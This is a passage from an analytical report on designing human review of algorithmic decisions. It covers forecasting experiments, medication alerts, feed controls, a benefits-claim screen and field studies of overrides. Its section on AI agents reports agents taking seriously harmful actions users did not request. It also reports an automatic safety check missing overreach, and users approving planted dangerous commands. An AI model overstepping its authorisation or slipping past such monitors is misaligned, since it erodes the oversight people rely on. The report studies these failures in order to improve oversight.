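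Letting people adjust the model in the first round also seems to have made them more willing to give up that control. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to do so in the first round. But the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how poor their forecasts could be.

These results matter most where people can ignore the model, as a shopper or an independent forecaster can. A benefits agent whose employer requires the matching tool will use it whether or not they can edit its output, so allowing edits is justified only if the edits improve decisions.

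### What later experiments add

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When people could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Fifty bikes is a much looser limit than two percentiles, since the model's average error was about 80.

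The researchers also showed some participants graphs of how the weather and the time of day affected the forecasts. The graphs made little difference to how many chose the model (63.9% with the graphs, 60.2% without) and had less effect than giving participants control.

People who could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who could not, but all three groups would have done better by copying the model every time. The average error was 128 bikes for people who could not change the forecasts, 110 for those who could change them by up to 50, and 100 for those with no limit. Still, 68 people beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that users can find and correct a model's shortcomings. Some may have done so, but a person who makes small random changes to 20 forecasts will also beat the model fairly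 often by luck.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people, mostly students, the same maths-test task and let them choose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. Participants knew the two were equally accurate. When they had to submit the recommendation unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often.

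The average error also rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, but people who could make changes were more confident in their forecasts. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the very wrong ones they did adjust.

This is understandable, because participants saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student's profile suggests a high score but the student did badly, the profile will mislead a person too. A benefits agent who can phone the claimant is more likely to notice such a case. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly note that when forecasters have important information that the model lacks, large adjustments may improve accuracy, and a tight limit would prevent them.

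Many outputs also can't be adjusted slightly. An agent can lower a forecast by two percentiles, but someone reviewing a diagnosis code for renal failure can only keep, replace or remove it.

### The effort balance

For a decision such as approve or decline, a reviewer can only accept or override the output. The *effort balance* is the difference in work between the two. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval, the design favours acceptance, even if managers tell staff to use their own judgement.

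A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *q* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the output is wrong. Let *v* be the number of minutes the reviewer would be willing to spend to get the case right instead of wrong, and *e* the extra minutes it takes to override. Overriding changes the chance of a right decision from 1 − *q* to *q*, so it is worth the reviewer's time if

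(2*q* − 1) × *v* > *e*

Suppose *v* is 10 minutes. If an override takes 10 extra seconds, the reviewer should override once they are about 51% sure that the output is wrong. If it takes six extra minutes, they have to be more than 80% sure. They then accept outputs that they think are 51% to 80% likely to be wrong, and the log records this as agreement. If an override takes 10 extra minutes or more, they never override.

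An organisation may make overrides harder to stop reviewers from rejecting so many correct outputs. The extra work deters reviewers from making the overrides they feel least sure about. Some of those overrides would have been correct, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Making a recommendation slightly easier to accept than to change may not do much harm. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the recommendation was already in the answer box, so submitting it was easiest. Participants still changed it 63% of the time. But they made only 20 forecasts and were paid for accuracy, so staff with a long queue of claims might behave differently.

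Reviewers also think about how an override will look. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which a worker overrides a more accurate algorithm to appear skilled, because always agreeing with it would suggest that the worker had nothing to add. The problem gets worse when the algorithm is less certain. If managers treat every override as a nuisance, staff could instead keep their doubts to themselves.

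### Who should have to give a reason?

Organisations often want to know why reviewers disagree with a model, and asking for a written reason is an obvious way to find out. An agent who handles 40 claims a day, changes the code the model assigned to four of them and takes 30 seconds to write each reason would spend two minutes a day writing reasons.

| A reason is required for | Time per day | Effect on the choice | What the organisation learns |
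|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 2 minutes | Favours acceptance | Why agents disagree, but nothing about how they check the rest |
| Both choices | 20 minutes | Favours neither | Why agents agree and disagree, if they write honest reasons |
| Neither choice | None | Favours neither | Only which code the agent chose |

Asking agents for a reason only when they override the model takes little time, but all of the work falls on those who disagree. Asking for a reason either way removes that disincentive but requires ten times as many reasons, and 36 of the 40 would explain why the agent agreed. Many agents would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for no reasons is fastest, but the organisation then has to guess why the model fails.

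For routine decisions, it would probably be better to ask agents to explain a random tenth of their cases after they have decided, whichever code they chose. Each agent would then write about four reasons a day, which takes the same two minutes as explaining every override. Each agent would explain an override only once every two or three days, but an office of 50 agents would produce about 20 override explanations a day.

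A written reason is worth the time when an agent refuses a payment, and the agent should give one whether or not the model proposed the refusal. The agent then can't avoid the extra work by agreeing with the model.

### Medication alerts

Hospitals faced this problem long before the current wave of AI. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns about dangerous combinations. The doctor can easily dismiss a *soft* alert, but a *hard stop* blocks the order, and any workaround takes extra steps, such as phoning the pharmacy.

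Clinicians ignore many of these warnings, especially those that seem clinically unimportant, according to PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a US government summary of a randomised trial published in 2010. Strom and colleagues tested whether a nearly hard stop would work better. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong.

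The trial included 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Standard practice | Nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 148 | 194 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug | 20 (13.5%) | 111 (57.2%) |
| Clinician reordered the drug | 128 (86.5%) | 83 (42.8%) |

The new alert halved the override rate. But after about six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed at once, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of them was harmed. But Strom said the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* Perhaps he counted the delays as harm.

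At the standard rate, clinicians would have dropped the drug after about 26 of the 194 alerts. The nearly hard stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders but delayed four treatments, or one for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the delays were justified depends on how much harm the 85 orders would have done, which can't be determined from a trial that measured prescribing. The trial's measure of success was also flawed, because it included any case in which a doctor was right to want both drugs but gave up after seeing the alert.

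One alternative is to let an urgent order through immediately and have a pharmacist check it within the hour. Patients would get the drug on time, but some would start a dangerous combination before the check.

### Redesigning the alert

More recent alerts are designed to make the safer choice easier, not only to make the risky one harder. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a system at Sanford Health, an American hospital group. Some patients break down certain painkillers slowly because of their genes. When a doctor prescribes one of these drugs for one of these patients, the alert removes it by default and offers to order naproxen, which suits them better, so the doctor doesn't have to find a substitute. In 2023, Sanford also switched the alerts off in surgical areas, where the orders are active only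 briefly, so that staff would see fewer of them.

Alerts can also be wrong. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts about newer blood thinners. Of 243 alerts, 16 were false because the patient's data were incomplete. If those 16 had been hard stops, they might have blocked sound prescriptions. Two kinds of alert also had errors in their design or operation, which the team found and fixed quickly.

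Doctors who are unsure what to do may need a colleague's help more than a better alert. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes an alert with a button that asks a specialist pharmacist to review the prescription and recommend changes. The button makes asking for help about as easy as dismissing the alert, but the hospital needs enough pharmacists to answer. For prescriptions that patients already have, the system first notifies the pharmacist, who decides whether to contact the doctor.

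### Controls over recommendation feeds

A prescription can be rejected before the patient takes it, but a user who rejects a video in a feed has already seen it. Rejecting the video is therefore useful only if it changes what the system recommends next.

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested whether YouTube's controls stop it from recommending videos similar to those a user rejects. They worked for Mozilla and used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed a randomly chosen YouTube control in the background. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to judge whether later recommendations resembled the rejected video.

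In tests, "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and removing a video from the watch history prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations, Engadget reported. "Don't recommend channel" worked best.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a much better result on the same site. The study used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then tried one method of removing that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic's recommendations beside a video while it plays.

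Both results may be right. The automated accounts pressed the button whenever they found a video on the topic, and did nothing else. Real people might press it once and then watch something similar. The studies also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos that resembled the rejected one, while Liu and colleagues counted videos from a fixed list of channels.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Those who had used it to remove unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

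Another weakness is that an effective control can be hard to find. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained automated TikTok accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account to compare different actions on the same viewing history. Some copies skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then used the "Not Interested" button. Both reduced the unwanted videos, and the button usually worked better, even though those accounts had watched the videos first. But users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find the button.

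Some accounts then stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic came back to dominate many of their feeds, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. This could be reasonable, because people change their minds, but for someone trying to give up gambling, watching one betting video is weak evidence of wanting more. A designer could let users block a topic until they unblock it themselves, so that a lapse doesn't cancel an earlier decision.

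These findings may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such tests reproduce poorly and go out of date quickly. It also warns that automated accounts often behave unlike real users. Platforms have to keep testing their controls to know whether they still work.

### Controls that only feel like control

User satisfaction is not a good test of how much control users have. König cites a 2018 study by Vaccaro and colleagues (not the Vaccaro who wrote the meta-analysis) suggesting that even placebo controls, which have no effect on the output, can make users more satisfied. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by at most ten percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust them freely.

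The forecasting limit at least helped people make better predictions. A placebo button on a feed gives users nothing they asked for, and may stop them from looking for a setting that works. A designer can test a button by comparing what the system does for users who press it with what it does for similar users who don't. If the outputs are the same, the designer should remove the button.

### A screen for the benefits agent

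We can apply these findings to the agent who checks condition codes for DWP. Suppose a claimant writes, "Exhausted since I had a virus two years ago. Kidney tests were normal." The model suggests chronic renal failure. The following screen is an untested proposal.

| Part of the screen | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Claimant's description | The full text, at the top |
| Suggested codes | The model's three closest matches with short definitions, its first choice marked, and a search box for the full list |
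| Default | No code selected |
| Reliability | A note such as "Recent checks found this code wrong in 6 of 40 claims" |
| Accepting | Click the model's first choice, then "Continue" |
| Overriding | Click another code, then "Continue", with no written reason or approval |
| Second opinion | An "Ask a specialist" button that sends the claim to a named team |
| Undo | A "Change code" button that works until the end of the next working day |

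If no code is pre-selected, the agent has to click once, whether they agree or disagree with the model. If each click takes two seconds, this adds 80 seconds to a day of 40 claims. Pre-selecting the model's choice would save that time, but then only agents who disagreed would have to do anything.

The search box matters because agents can mistake three suggestions for a complete list, as the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues may have done with five diagnoses. The reliability note should come from regular checks of a random sample of claims, because overrides alone leave out the errors that agents miss.

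During the undo period, the software keeps the code in the claim and doesn't send it to other systems. The office should start with a period of one working day, then adjust it based on how soon agents usually notice their own mistakes. If a payment depends on the code, the software should send the code immediately and pass any later correction to every system that has a copy.

The agent also decides whether to award the benefit, and that step needs different rules. An award should take effect at once, because the claimant may need the money. The agent should have to give a short reason for a refusal, and the letter should not go out until the end of the day, so that the agent can still withdraw the refusal.

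The new screen needs to be tested against the current one on claims with known answers. If the model is right 91.4% of the time, raising the share of wrong codes that reviewers catch from 40% to 60% would fix about 17 more codes per 1,000 claims. But a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the share of correct codes they accept would cancel that gain.

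## Reviewing the plans and actions of AI agents

An official using the condition-code screen makes one judgement per claim, but one reviewing the work of an *AI agent* may have to make many more. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching files or sending messages, and it may take dozens of steps to finish a task. (DWP also calls its staff agents, so from here on "agent" means the software and "official" means the person.) An agent given a whole DWP claim might read the claimant's description, choose a code, request medical records, draft a decision and send the letter. If it chose renal failure for a claim about fatigue, it would request kidney records, find nothing wrong in them and draft a refusal. An official who read only the letter might find it reasonable.

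Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions sampled. Programmers can read the code, test it and restore earlier versions, so they are probably better able to catch and undo an agent's mistakes than most users.

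### When to involve the user

Designers can involve the user at different points, and products often combine several of these designs.

| Design | Decisions for the user | Delay | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | One per step | The agent waits at every step | What each action does and what else it could affect |
| Approve risky actions only | A few per task, if the system sorts actions well | The agent waits at those steps | The same, plus why this action is risky |
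| Approve a plan | One per task, plus any revisions | One wait before work starts | Whether the approach suits the task, and what the plan leaves out |
| Monitor and interrupt | As many as the user chooses | None until the user steps in | What the agent is doing, what it has already done and what trouble looks like |
| Review the finished work | One large decision per task | None along the way, but mistakes may mean starting again | Enough to judge a result that the user did not watch take shape |

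Approving every action can slow an agent down considerably. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. A user who takes a minute to answer one approval request more than doubles that time. Monitoring avoids the wait but requires the user to keep watching for problems that may never occur. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes.

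Reviewing the finished work takes less time but misses some of what the agent did to produce it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that an agent can delete data or read a secret without leaving a trace in the code it produces. Likewise, the official reading the refusal letter can't tell whether the agent sent the claimant's details to the wrong hospital.

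The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Wu and colleagues describe a scheme that defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When they put these roles in a draft questionnaire, pilot participants found them hard to interpret. Users might have the same problem with a settings menu that asked them to pick a role.

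### How often users approve and interrupt

Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them.

Many users stop permission requests from appearing. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

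Its February study compared users with different amounts of experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experience may not be the whole explanation, because heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

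In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent somewhat less often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. But they objected to its response after about 46% of prompts, and they either interrupted or objected on about half of all prompts.

### Neglect or monitoring?

Anthropic argues that experienced users have shifted from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring fewer approvals can be sensible.

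The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has switched requests off has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users paid no more attention than before. People also interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. (Claude itself classified the reasons.)

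A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests. Users may also reject a sound plan just to change a detail, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that they review plans well.

*SWE-chat* gives a reason not to treat frequent objections as proof of good review, since users who object often can still overlook important problems. Users objected about equally often whether they wrote code with the agent or left all the writing to it, but code written entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of code they wrote together.

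Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. That could be sensible, since a developer who approves requests to read files without close review but studies every deletion would be in that 61%. More worryingly, developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and so did those who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices. The survey doesn't establish why, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents and receive more requests. The sample was also not representative, and people may misjudge how carefully they review.

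Monitoring suits actions that a user can undo. If the agent sends a refusal letter within a second, the official has no time to stop it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions on its public service were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is one in every 125 actions, so a long task could easily include one. For agents that work without step-by-step approval, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long a person takes to respond to an alert and then to take competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

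### A dangerous command among the requests

An organisation needs to know the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, to tell neglect from good judgement. Anthropic measured it by deliberately planting errors. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring, and approving the command did no harm.

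Anthropic compared them with *auto mode*, in which a separate model checks actions and blocks those it considers risky. Its published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

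Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is a likely explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

These figures may understate how well people protect their own work, because the testers had no project of their own at risk and were probably keen to finish. The study also supports a new default in a product that Anthropic sells, and Anthropic did not report how often testers rejected safe commands. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so the low catch rate is hard to dismiss.

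The automatic check does less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 cases where an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

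Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Asking users about the plan

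Users who approve a plan make one larger decision instead of many small ones, but they can accept a plausible plan as readily as any other output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cognitive forcing helps.

The researchers recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States for five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, tidied council minutes and a news summary. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

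Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, then did one of four things:

- *Assumptions:* they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words
- *What-if:* they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed
- *Both:* they answered the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions
- *None:* they clicked "Proceed"

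They then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the error or correctly reported none.

| Questions | Participants | Accuracy in the main results | Adjusted "accuracy" in the appendix | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | 33% | Lowest |
| Both | 59 | Second | 42% | In between |
| None | 60 | Third | 52% | In between |
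| What-if | 50 | Lowest | 58% | Highest |

The appendix percentages are in the opposite order from the main results. The appendix model also reverses which tasks were easier, so its percentages may be error rates rather than accuracy rates. If so, adjusted accuracy was 67% with the assumptions questions, 58% with both types, 48% with neither and 42% with the what-if questions. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, only the order in the main results is safe to use.

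People who answered the assumptions questions relied on faulty work less than those who answered the what-if questions (*p* = 0.008). The test result implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. No other difference in overreliance was statistically reliable, including the one between the assumptions questions and no questions. The experiment therefore did not establish that the assumptions questions work better than a "Proceed" button, although Ghosh and colleagues call them the most effective design.

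The assumptions questions did not measurably add to the mental load of the tasks, and participants rated them as less demanding than the two sets together. Combining the sets did not reliably improve accuracy or reduce overreliance, although participants rated the combination the most helpful.

Ghosh and colleagues also say that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but that difference could be due to chance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both sets, six preferred the assumptions questions overall and four preferred the what-if questions.

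The interviews suggest how such questions could help. Five of the 12 people had concentrated on the draft more than the plan. The questions prompted people to return to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source.

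The wording of the prompts may matter as much as the kind of thinking they encourage. GPT-4o wrote the options about assumptions separately for each step, while the what-if questions followed a template. Participants may have benefited from seeing specific statements they could check against the source. In a live product, a model that has misunderstood the task might write equally mistaken options.

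The experiment also assumed that the AI followed its plan. A real agent may depart from a good plan, so approving the plan can't replace checking consequential actions. If the official approves "request relevant medical records", the software should still show which records the agent is about to request, and from whom.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes beyond badly designed requests because current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". (This is Avijit Ghosh, not Ahana Ghosh, who led the writing experiment.)

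They first argue that an agent produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than its user can follow while trying to get something else done. The user approves requests to keep the work moving and gradually stops reading them. Because the agent does most of the task, the user also loses track of where the task stands and gets less practice at doing it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this *irony of automation*, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more by itself.

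Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careless approval even more likely.

Some steps of this argument have more support than others. The fall in testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue, but it happened within a session, so it can't show lasting damage. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work and early evidence from people writing essays with AI. None of this directly measures whether months of supervising agents make someone worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

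Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** users record their own view first, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind before a consequential action.
- **Decision design:** developers limit what the agent may do without approval, automate checks that need no judgement, and group related actions so that users can review them together.
- **Monitoring of reviewers:** organisations look for signs that attention is falling, such as faster approvals of more complex actions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.
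- **Training:** users regularly do the task without AI, and learn what errors to expect and how to recognise their own fatigue.
- **Scheduling:** users take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long periods of supervision.
- **Roles:** organisations choose supervisors who know the work, don't benefit from approving it and don't have output targets that punish careful checking.

Breaks and rotation work even when users don't notice that they are tired. But the paper does not test the remedies on people supervising agents, and the mixed results for cognitive forcing are a reason to try the friction proposals on a small scale first.

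Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while the plan is still changing. They accept that better tools, such as batch review and clearer requests, would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because no interface can make up for a shift that is too long or a supervisor who doesn't know the work.

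### Fewer requests, and more important ones

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by automating routine approvals. In auto mode, the agent can read files without asking, and it can edit files within the project because programmers can review and undo those changes. An automatic check examines all other actions, including shell commands. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

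Blocking only the actions that a check flags as dangerous is a form of selective review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A user who reviews each action and performs like Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of the ten. A check that blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, the rates Anthropic measured on its employees' work, would stop about nine dangerous actions and four safe ones. The remaining dangerous action would go ahead without anyone seeing it.

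If the system sends those 13 blocked actions to the user, the user reviews 13 requests instead of 1,000 and should refuse most of them. But a user who still approved by habit would let most of the nine dangerous actions through, so asking could be less safe than blocking them. These requests should therefore look different from routine ones and explain what the check found.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They also treat expert attention as scarce, and their proposals include automated pre-checks. But they would still want users to keep practising the work, because someone who sees only rare and difficult requests needs more skill and has fewer chances to maintain it. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this, since it tested how people handle routine requests, not how they handle a few important ones after months of automation.

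The system could instead learn when each user wants to be asked. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype programming agent that adjusts how often it asks based on the user's past approvals, rejections and corrections of plans. Its designers have not yet run a controlled user study. A system like this could treat habitual approval as confidence and ask less often when the user has stopped paying attention. Designers could guard against that with a fixed list of actions that always need approval, whatever the user's history.

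Developers seem to want limits of this kind. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Most developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

For the benefits claim, the agent could read the description, suggest a code and draft a letter without interrupting the official, because all of that is easy to change. It should stop for the official's approval before requesting records from outside DWP or sending a refusal. If the screen showed only "Allow the agent to send the letter?", the official would have to reconstruct the whole case. It should show the letter, the records the agent used, and the claimant's own words beside the chosen code. An official who sees "Exhausted since I had a virus"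 next to "chronic renal failure" can catch the error before the refusal goes out.

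## What overrides have changed in courts, child protection, hiring and lending

An official can often spot a wrong condition code at once by comparing it with the claimant's own words, but many professionals never find out so clearly whether an algorithm was wrong. A judge who sets bail for someone a model rated as safe will not learn what that person would have done without bail. Researchers studying real overrides therefore have to work out whether the person or the algorithm was right, and their findings vary widely. Workers at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania made up for many faulty risk scores. In one American city's bail courts, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

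### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a model recommends releasing 100 arrested people without bail, and a judge sets bail for 20 of them. The court can count how many of the other 80 miss a hearing or commit a new crime, but not how many of the 20 would have done so without bail. It therefore doesn't know which overrides were mistakes. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

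If the 20 stay out of trouble, that doesn't show whether bail made the difference or they were never a danger. Hiring has the same problem, because employers never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Laboratory studies avoid the problem by using cases with known answers. Field studies need either an outcome recorded for everyone, for example in hospital records, or a way to infer the missing outcomes from similar cases.

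### Faulty scores at a child-protection hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker who wanted to close it without an investigation needed a supervisor's approval.

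A fault made the tool misread some of those records, often by counting past events as zero. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, 57% of those given it by mistake, and about 45% of reports overall. They had noticed something different about the mislabelled reports, but still investigated them at a higher rate than reports overall.

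Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group received services, compared with 15% in the second, so the workers seem to have responded to real need. But data on services exist only for investigated families, so the study can't show what happened to the children whose reports workers closed.

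The main weakness is that De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the correctly calculated score as the right answer. They therefore tested whether workers could make up for bad data, not whether they could recognise when a properly working model is wrong about a child. The workers were also well placed to catch this fault, because they could open the records that the tool had misread and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. Workers hired later may not have that skill.

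### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in one Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new report, which the team read separately. It came with no recommendation, and the teams did not have to use it.

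The researchers measured harm by hospital visits anywhere in the state. Hospitals record these visits whether or not anyone investigated the family, so this measure avoids much of the problem of unseen outcomes.

| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | −21% | 0.068 |
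| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

The fall in injuries could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. All six became less common, which makes a real benefit more believable, but repeating the trial would still be valuable.

Teams that saw the score chose different children to investigate, although they still investigated about 30% of reports and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, so the teams had probably become better at recognising who was safe.

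The teams' notes suggest a reason. The share of discussions in which teams mentioned siblings or custody was about 4 percentage points higher when the score was available, and the difference was similar for the timing of events. Perhaps teams with the score didn't have to piece together the family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

The trial varied whether teams saw the score, but not whether they could depart from it, so it is better evidence that the algorithm helped the workers than that the workers improved on the algorithm. Grimon and Mills could not test automatic decisions, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Instead they estimated the best result that such decisions could have achieved. They assumed, for example, that children would have been no worse off if workers had skipped the investigations the algorithm would not have chosen.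 Teams with the score did about as well as this generous estimate or slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance.

They also considered a rule like Allegheny's, which pushes workers to investigate the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 with it. Teams that could see the score had already found most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught.

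### One risk assessment, two kinds of judge

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment. It uses an arrested person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

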